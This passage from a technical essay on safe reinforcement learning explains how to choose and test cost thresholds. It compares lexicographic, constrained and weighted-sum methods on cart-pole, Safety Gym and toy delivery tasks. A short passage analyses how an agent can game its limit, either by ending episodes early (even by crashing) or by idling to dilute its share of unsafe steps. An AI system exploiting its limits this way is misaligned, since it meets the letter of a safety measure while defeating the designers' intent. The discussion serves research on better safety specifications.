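Only the full method avoided the obstacle, and its goal return was about 40% lower than that of LPA or LPPO. According to the paper, the other learners failed because they concentrated on the goal early in training and settled on poor policies. In two harder tasks with a second goal, the full method was again the only one to complete every objective. When the experimenters reversed the ranking of the goals, the agent earned more from whichever goal ranked higher.

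A strict ordering would nevertheless rank the full method last in the table, because its return for staying on the map is 98 instead of 100. *LPPG-RL* attributes the missing two points to leftover random exploration and counts the objective as complete. Counting it this way is reasonable, but it amounts to allowing a small slack.

The same issue arises in a test on a simulated humanoid, where the objectives in order of priority are staying upright, moving forward and saving energy. Over five runs, LPPG-RL averaged 543 for staying upright and 108 for moving forward, while ordinary PPO with a weighted reward averaged 571 and 62. Comparing these averages strictly in order of priority favors PPO, although its lead of 28 on staying upright is smaller than the variation between its runs.

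A constrained learner could have been added to the one-goal task without much difficulty. It would have been rewarded for reaching the goal, with budgets of zero for leaving the map and for entering the obstacle. Some policy can meet both budgets, so the constrained and lexicographic learners would have the same exact solution, and any difference in their results would have come from training.

### Changing the limits without retraining

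*Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests the action filter on a cart that balances a pole. The agent should use as little force as possible, keep the pole within 0.03 radians of upright and keep the cart within 0.1 meters of the center. The angle limit ranks above the position limit. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa trained one network for each of the three costs. The baseline was a single network trained on a weighted sum of these costs. They tried limits of 5% and 15% on the time spent outside each range, without retraining their three networks. All results are averages over 100 episodes.

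| Controller | Time outside position range | Time outside angle range | Average force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force network alone | 73.8% | 22.3% | 0.29 N |
| Angle network alone | 48.1% | 0.7% | 0.39 N |
| Position network alone | 0.2% | 15.6% | 2.97 N |
| Lexicographic, limits of 5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.39 N |
| Lexicographic, limits of 15% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.17 N |
| Weighted sum, tuned for 5% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.54 N |

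The paper's text swaps the position and angle results for the 15% limits, so some of its figures differ from these. Both lexicographic controllers stay within their limits in either version.

The same three networks worked for both sets of limits, while the weighted sum would have needed new weights and new training for 15%. Training the three networks took about 1,200 episodes, compared with about 600 for the weighted-sum network, not counting the extensive search for its weights. Agents trained with Sauté RL can also accept a new budget without retraining, so this advantage is not unique to lexicographic methods.

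The difference in force is weaker evidence about the formulations. The weighted-sum controller was outside one range 0.5% of the time and outside the other 1.3% of the time, although it was allowed 5%. A Lagrangian learner would have responded by lowering the weights on the constraints, which should have reduced the force used. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa expect finer tuning to give better results.

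The lexicographic controller also left most of its 5% allowance unused. Its position network chose the action on 85% of steps, which happens only when no available action has an estimated cost within both limits. Yet the cart was outside its range only 0.3% of the time. The cost estimates were probably far too high, so the controller often behaved as if its limits were infeasible and used more force than it needed. A better network could correct the estimates without any change to the objective.

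### What a fair test needs

A fair test would first minimize cost alone to estimate the lowest attainable expected cost $c^*$. For each budget $d$, it would then give the thresholded learner a threshold of $-d$ and the constrained learner an effective budget of $\max(d,c^*)$. For a strict lexicographic learner, the experimenter can set the constrained learner's budget to the cost the lexicographic learner reaches, plus a small tolerance if the constrained algorithm needs one.

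In GridNav, this would mean training RCPO again with LDQN's cost as its limit. If RCPO met that limit and earned some reward, LDQN must have missed a better policy. If RCPO also earned nothing, it might be that no policy that safe can earn reward, although both learners could have missed one that does.

Both learners also need the same cost statistic, with the same discounting and starting states, and the same policy class. In the comparison by Miura and colleagues, only one of the two methods could randomize. Either both learners or neither should have information about the cost so far.

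The learners should share as much of their training method as possible, including network type, amount of data and tuning effort. This is necessary because learners in *LPPG-RL* with the same ranking of objectives differed in whether they hit the obstacle. A thresholded version of LPPO and a constrained version of PPO would be one suitable pair.

An experiment should include a loose budget, one just above $c^*$ and one below it, because the results can depend on how strict the limit is. The web page *solution quality* compares two constrained learners on a simulated humanoid that has to walk while limiting the size of its actions. Both found similarly good policies under an easy limit, but only one did well under a stricter limit. The experiment should also include two limits that can be met separately but not together. For the infeasible cases, the experimenter has to decide in advance which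 budget to give the constrained learner. Giving it the effective budget tests whether the algorithms agree, while giving it the original budget tests how it behaves when its problem has no solution.

Experiments should report average cost and the share of episodes over the limit separately, because policies with the same average cost, such as the corridor and the even mixture, can exceed the limit at different rates. If the learners were trained to limit expected cost, the share of episodes over the limit helps describe their policies, but it does not show that they failed at their task.

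Detecting rare violations requires many test episodes. If none of 250 independent episodes goes over the limit, the true violation rate could still be about 1.2%, because a policy with that rate has a 5% chance of producing this result. The experimenter should also report each trained agent's violation rate separately. If one of five agents goes over the limit in a quarter of its episodes and the other four never do, the combined rate is only 5%.

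Including a few problems small enough to solve exactly with a linear program also helps. For the delivery robot with $d=1$, both learners should reach an expected reward of 8 at an expected cost of 1. A learner that ends up always taking the corridor has either failed to learn or cannot randomize, and the experimenter can find out which before moving on to tasks whose solutions are unknown.

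## How to choose the threshold

Both formulations need the designer to supply a number, the budget $d$ or the threshold $-d$, and neither gives any help in choosing it. One workable order of steps is:

1. Say what harm the cost counts.
2. Choose the statistic to limit and the period it covers.
3. Find the lowest attainable cost.
4. Trace the best reward as the budget varies.
5. Set the number.
6. Train with a slightly tighter number, to leave a margin.
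7. Check the trained policy on held-out episodes, which played no part in training or selecting it.

If a regulation sets the threshold, steps 3 and 4 are still useful because they show whether any policy can meet it and how much it reduces the reward.

### What the cost counts

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves through a cluttered space. In the paper's experiments, every step on which the robot does anything unsafe counts as 1 toward the threshold. Entering a danger zone, knocking a vase, pressing the wrong button and touching a moving obstacle all count the same, and doing two at once counts no more than doing one. In a task with both danger zones and moving obstacles, a threshold of 25 therefore allows 25 steps of hitting obstacles just as it allows 25 steps inside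 a zone.

If the moving obstacles stand for people, the designer probably wants a separate cost for them, with its own budget. The simulator already outputs each kind of cost separately, but every extra cost needs another threshold. Tercan and Prabhu mention that Hayes and colleagues, working with several agents and objectives, had so many thresholds to set that their method used a heuristic to adjust them.

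The zero point matters too when the cost comes from human judgments. Wachi and colleagues describe fine-tuning language models as an emerging use of constrained methods, and cite Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023), which balances helpful replies against harmful ones. Suppose the cost is a harmfulness score from a second model trained only on comparisons between pairs of replies. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so a budget of 0 could be strict or lenient. The designer has to set the zero point in some other way, for example by asking people to judge single replies and placing zero at the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable ones.

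### The statistic and the period

A limit on expected cost suits harm that adds up, such as repair bills, while harm that should be rare calls for a limit on its probability, and harm that should be capped calls for a limit on each episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) point out in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode, averaged over episodes. If each unsafe step costs 1, ten separate unsafe steps and ten in a row both cost 10, but the longest run is 1 when they are separate and 10 when they are consecutive. The limit can also change during an episode. One of Wachi and colleagues' seven formulations has a separate limit for each time step, which could represent a speed limit that changes along a road.

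Discounting gives less weight to later harm. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash at step 200 counts for only 0.134, so a discounted budget of 0.1 allows one in about 75% of episodes, compared with 10% for a crash at the very start. An agent that gains from a risk can therefore stay within budget by taking it later.

Tightening the budget to allow for the discount, here to 0.0134, would also limit crashes at the start to about 1.3%. If episodes have a known maximum length, it is simpler not to discount the cost. But reward and cost then have different discount factors, so the penalized reward is no longer an ordinary discounted return, and the best policy may depend on the time step. A designer who has to keep the discount can measure the undiscounted cost of the trained policy and lower the discounted budget until that measurement is acceptable.

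In *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Giuseppi and Pietrabissa divide each limit by $1-\gamma$ to allow for discounting, which is exact for a steady rate that continues forever. An agent that violates the constraint on a share $p$ of steps has an expected discounted cost of

$$p\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{p}{1-\gamma}.$$

In their cart-pole test, $\gamma$ was 0.995, so a limit of 5% became a budget of 10.

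However, the runs in that test lasted only 200 steps. An agent that violates the constraint on every step has a discounted cost of about 127, not 200. If the cost estimates stop at the end of the run, a budget of 10 at the start allows a steady violation rate of about 7.9%, or a cart that is out of range on all of the last 25 steps (12.5% of the run). If the estimates instead treat the run as endless, they include violations on steps that never happen. Neither error caused a problem in the test, because the controller stayed well within its limits.

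The conversion fails for an event that can happen only once per episode. A crash that ends the episode adds at most 1 to the discounted total. With the same discount factor, a designer who wanted crashes in at most 5% of episodes would again get a budget of 10, which even a policy that crashed in every episode would meet.

Even without discounting, the strictness of a limit on total cost depends on episode length. Ray and colleagues allow a total cost of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps, which is 2.5% of steps. The same limit would be 12.5% of steps in a 200-step episode and would have no effect in a 20-step one.

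If the agent can influence the length of its episodes, it may be able to exploit the unit in which the threshold is set. Under a limit per episode, it can stay below the limit by ending an episode early, perhaps with the crash that the limit should prevent. Under a limit on the share of unsafe steps, it can lower the share by waiting somewhere harmless. Five unsafe steps in 100 are 5%, but another 100 steps of standing still reduce that to 2.5%. It is better to set the limit per unit of whatever creates the risk, such as per completed delivery or per hour spent near people.

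### The reward-budget curve

The budgets worth considering range from the lowest attainable cost $c^*$, which the designer finds by minimizing cost alone, to the lowest cost at which the agent can still earn its highest possible reward. A budget above this range cannot increase the reward further. For the delivery robot with its original three routes, the range is 0 to 2.

The next step is to solve the problem for several budgets in that range and plot the best reward against the budget. If the robot can choose its route by lottery, the curve follows the line $6+2d$ from the earlier coin example, so each extra unit of budget adds 2 units of reward until the curve levels off at 10 when $d=2$. Without lotteries, the best reward jumps from 6 to 6.5 at a budget of 1 and to 10 at a budget of 2.

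A designer who rules out lotteries therefore has only three budgets to consider. A budget of 1.9 gives the same policy as a budget of 1, but the lower budget is better if conditions may change. If a fourth route opened with a cost of 1.9 and a reward of 6.6, a robot with a budget of 1.9 would take it, nearly doubling its expected cost to gain 0.1 of reward.

With randomized policies, the curve never gets steeper as the budget rises. Mixing the best policies for two budgets gives a policy for any budget in between, so the curve between those budgets lies on or above the straight line joining its two endpoints. Solving for a few budgets may therefore be enough to trace the curve.

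Tercan and Prabhu class thresholds as preferences that a user states before the search, rather than choices made afterwards from a set of good solutions. Tracing the curve lets the designer see the solutions before choosing a threshold. This takes several training runs instead of one, but most people would find it easier to choose between "no accidents and a reward of 6" and "an accident on one trip in twenty and a reward of 8" than to name an acceptable expected cost with nothing to compare it with.

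Deterministic policies need more care, because evenly spaced budgets can miss a jump. Röpke and colleagues trace the best trade-offs with a series of constrained problems, choosing each from the answers so far. For the robot without lotteries, their two-objective method would run roughly as follows:

1. Find the two ends of the curve: the detour, with cost 0 and reward 6, and the shortcut, with cost 2 and reward 10.
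2. Ask for a policy with a cost below 2 and a reward above 6. The answer is the corridor, with cost 1 and reward 6.5.
3. Two gaps remain. The larger one lies between the corridor and the shortcut, so ask for a cost below 2 and a reward above 6.5. No policy qualifies.
4. Ask for a cost below 1 and a reward above 6. Again no policy qualifies, so the curve is complete.

The gaps remaining at each stage limit what the search can have missed. After step 2, for example, no undiscovered policy with a cost between 1 and 2 can have a reward above 10. The number of problems can grow exponentially with the number of objectives, so a full trace is more practical with one or two costs than with ten. The guarantee assumes that the solver finds a suitable policy whenever one exists, which a neural network may not do. Röpke and colleagues add a procedure that corrects an earlier answer when a later one contradicts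 it.

### The multiplier as a price

The slope of the curve is the Lagrange multiplier. For the robot with lotteries, it is 2 at any budget strictly between 0 and 2, so loosening the budget by 0.1 raises the best reward by 0.2. Above 2, the multiplier is zero, so the budget has no effect on the best reward.

The Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the available policies trade reward for cost at the budget, and the designer can compare it with how much reward avoiding the harm is worth. The threshold implies a much more extreme weighting, with no weight on cost below the budget and unlimited weight on cost above it. Hardly anyone values harm this way, except where a law or a physical tolerance creates a real boundary.

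Suppose the designer would give up 5 units of reward to avoid one unit of cost. If the multiplier is 2, the budget is too loose, because tightening it by one unit reduces reward by only 2 units. If the designer would give up only 1 unit of reward, the budget is too tight. Since the robot's multiplier is the same at every budget, this reasoning always leads to one end of the budget range.

The two-leg delivery, with a fast and a safe route on each leg, is more typical. The fast route costs 2 on either leg. It adds 4 to the reward on the first leg and 3 on the second. Each extra unit of budget therefore adds 2 to the reward up to a budget of 2, then 1.5 up to a budget of 4, and nothing after that. A designer who values a unit of cost at 1.8 units of reward would set the budget at 2.

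A weighted sum with a weight of 1.8 would have selected the same policy, but it would not keep the expected cost at 2 when rewards change. If the fast route on the second leg later adds 5 to the reward instead of 3, the weighted sum takes the fast route on both legs, which doubles the expected cost. With a budget of 2, the robot switches to taking the fast route only on the second leg instead of only on the first, and the multiplier rises from between 1.5 and 2 to between 2 and 2.5. The designer can then decide whether the extra reward justifies more harm.

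In two situations, the multiplier does not usefully measure the gain from a larger budget. At a budget of exactly $c^*$, Slater's condition fails and the multiplier has no upper limit. Without lotteries, the curve consists of flat stretches and jumps, so a slightly larger budget produces either no gain or a large one. The multiplier's value at the end of training can also be wrong if the learner has not converged, so it is safer to calculate the slope from two points on the curve.

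### An absolute level or a slack

An absolute threshold is suitable when the limit comes from an outside standard. Suppose a company accepts at most two serious accidents a year from robots that make 100,000 trips a year. The limit is then a probability of 0.00002 per trip, however hard the trips are. If the company doubles the number of trips and still accepts only two accidents, the limit should halve.

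Slack suits an unmeasured environment because you can set it before knowing $c^*$. But the harm it allows grows with the difficulty of the task, as the closed detour showed. The table shows the effective budget when all the delivery robot's routes have the same extra cost.

| Extra cost on every route | Threshold, $d=1$ | Slack of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5, over the limit | 6 |

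In the last row, the designer can see that the threshold has failed. The slack, however, still works as intended even though the robot causes six times as much harm as in the first row. A designer who uses slack should therefore also set a ceiling on total harm, above which the agent stops and asks for help.

Slack can also go on the task instead of on safety. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, rank the task first and the avoidance of side effects second, and the slack is the loss of task performance that the user will accept. They calculate the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether:

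1. Find the best expected reward for the task with all actions available.
2. Remove every action that causes a side effect, and find the best expected reward again.
3. The slack is the difference. If the agent can no longer do its task, the slack is infinite.

In their test, an agent crosses a grid with puddles. A move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed, and driving through a puddle at high speed splashes anyone nearby. If the best route crosses three unavoidable puddles with people nearby, the agent has to slow down three times, so the slack is 3. For the delivery robot, removing the corridor and the shortcut lowers the best reward from 10 to 6, so the slack is 4.

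This number is how much task performance the agent must give up to cause no harm, and it is useful even in a method that ranks safety first. If the loss is small, the designer can set the safety budget to zero. If it is infinite or more than the user will accept, Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user choose the slack. Too small a slack leads to more side effects when the task is ranked first, whereas too small a safety budget leads to less reward when safety is ranked first.

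### A margin and a test

A policy trained to a budget of 1 may have a true expected cost somewhat above 1, and a finite test cannot distinguish 0.99 from 1.01. Designers therefore train with a tighter budget than the real one. The curve shows how much reward this loses. For the robot with lotteries, each 0.1 cut from the budget lowers the reward by 0.2.

Suppose the real budget is 1 and the robot mixes the detour and the shortcut. An expected cost of 1 corresponds to accidents on 5% of trips. The designer tests the trained policy on 300 held-out trips and wants at most a 5% chance of approving a policy that is at or over the budget. The designer must then reject any policy that has more than eight accidents on those trips.

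| Budget in training | Reward | Accidents expected in 300 trips | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 15 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | about 66% |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 4.5 | about 96% |

A policy that exactly meets the budget almost always fails the test. More test trips allow a smaller margin. With 3,000 trips, a policy trained to a budget of 0.8 passes more than 80% of the time and earns 7.6.

The margin also has to cover differences between training and use, which testing in a simulator can't reveal. If accidents happen on 15% of trips on the real shortcut instead of 10%, a policy trained to a budget of 1 has an expected cost of 1.5, while one trained to 0.5 has an expected cost of 0.75.

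*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) analyzes the same trade-off when the threshold is uncertain. A strict estimate of the threshold leads to fewer violations than a known, fixed threshold but a larger loss of reward during learning, and a loose estimate does the opposite. The paper proposes blending the two estimates with a parameter between 0 and 1, but its theorems cover only the extremes.

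If the margin is too large, no policy can meet the training budget. For example, if the lowest attainable cost $c^*$ is 0.5 and the real budget is 0.6, a margin of 0.2 gives a training budget of 0.4. The designer should check that both budgets are at least $c^*$.

If $n$ independent episodes contain no violations, the true violation rate is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The earlier calculation for 250 clean episodes used a case of this rule, and 300 clean episodes bound the rate at about 1%. A policy with a true rate just below 1% will still usually have at least one violation in 300 episodes. Even at a true rate of 0.5%, a policy completes 300 episodes without a violation only 22% of the time.

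The company that accepts two accidents in 100,000 trips would need about 150,000 trips without an accident, more than a year of operation, to support the claim that it meets its limit. A designer in that position could instead count more frequent events, such as near misses, but would then have to show how many near misses occur for each accident.

The test episodes also have to be new. Suppose a designer trains 20 policies, each with a true violation rate of 1%, tests each on 300 episodes and keeps one with no violations. There is a 63% chance that at least one policy will have no violations in its test, even though all 20 are equally safe. The designer should test the selected policy again on fresh episodes and use only that result.

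### Limits in published work

Ray and colleagues used a budget of 25 for every constrained learner in Safety Gym, across all robots and tasks. They say the threshold is for the human designer to choose, but give no reason for choosing 25. Later experiments used the same budget, including Moghimi and Ávila Pires's on CarGoal1 and Tetteh and Fleming's on three navigation tasks.

A threshold of 25 unsafe steps fits poorly with Ray and colleagues' argument for constraints. They write that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer, and that the constraint threshold corresponds to this point. (They add that multi-objective methods have no standard equivalent, but thresholded lexicographic objectives had provided one since 1998.) It is hard to see why that point would be 25, or why it would be the same for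 a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. They also argue that training runs should be scored by all their costs, not only the excess over the threshold, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. If that is right, reducing cost below 25 still makes the system safer, so 25 is not a saturation point.

The same threshold can also be much harder to meet on one task than on another. Safety Gym has two levels with obstacles, and the second is more crowded. With the same budget on both, one Lagrangian learner earned 51% of an unconstrained agent's reward on the first level and 15% on the second. Some of the difference may come from learning problems, since the constrained learners struggled to make the four-legged robot walk safely.

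*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) defends setting a different limit for each task according to its difficulty. As a check, it applied a limit of 20 to all its tasks. Three of the four methods still earned rewards of about 23 to 24 on a goal-reaching task, but all four earned less than 2 on a box-pushing task and no more than 2.7 on a button-pressing task. The paper concludes that a uniform limit makes the methods impossible to tell apart on the harder tasks.

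That is a good reason for a benchmark, whose purpose is to compare methods, but not for a deployed robot. Like slack, a threshold chosen this way lets the robot do more harm when its task is harder, even though a collision hurts a person just as much whatever the task. Neither convention therefore gives a designer a threshold to copy, and a published claim that a policy is "safe" may mean only that its average cost was below a number chosen for convenience.

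### Changing the threshold later

A threshold may need to change because regulations change or because a designer wants to start with a strict limit and relax it. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa claim that their networks need no retraining when the thresholds change. In one sense this is true, because the controller uses the thresholds only to filter its actions, not in training. The claim also held for the two settings in the cart-pole test.

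Changing the threshold can make correct cost estimates wrong, because it changes how the agent will behave later. In the earlier example of a delivery with two legs and a quick option on each, the estimates that are correct under a budget of 0 are based on the robot being slow on the second leg. If the designer raises the budget to 1 without updating the estimates, the robot takes the quick option on both legs and goes over budget.

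The networks also limit how far the designer can tighten a threshold. In the cart-pole test, even the network trained only to hold the pole's angle let it leave the range 0.7% of the time. A limit of 0.1% would probably require a better network, regardless of the filter.

Other methods, such as Sauté RL, make the budget an input to the policy. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for a single policy that works for any threshold from 0 to the length of the episode and is safe with high probability during both learning and use.

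Yang and colleagues criticize BC-Safe because it needs retraining for every new threshold. Their own algorithm, LexiSafe, has a similar limitation. Its reward phase trains the policy against a fixed threshold, so changing the threshold requires rerunning at least that phase.

Whichever method the designer uses, they need to retest the agent after changing the threshold. Passing tests under a limit of 5% is no evidence of how the same networks will perform under a limit of 15%, because the agent will take different actions and reach states it used to avoid.
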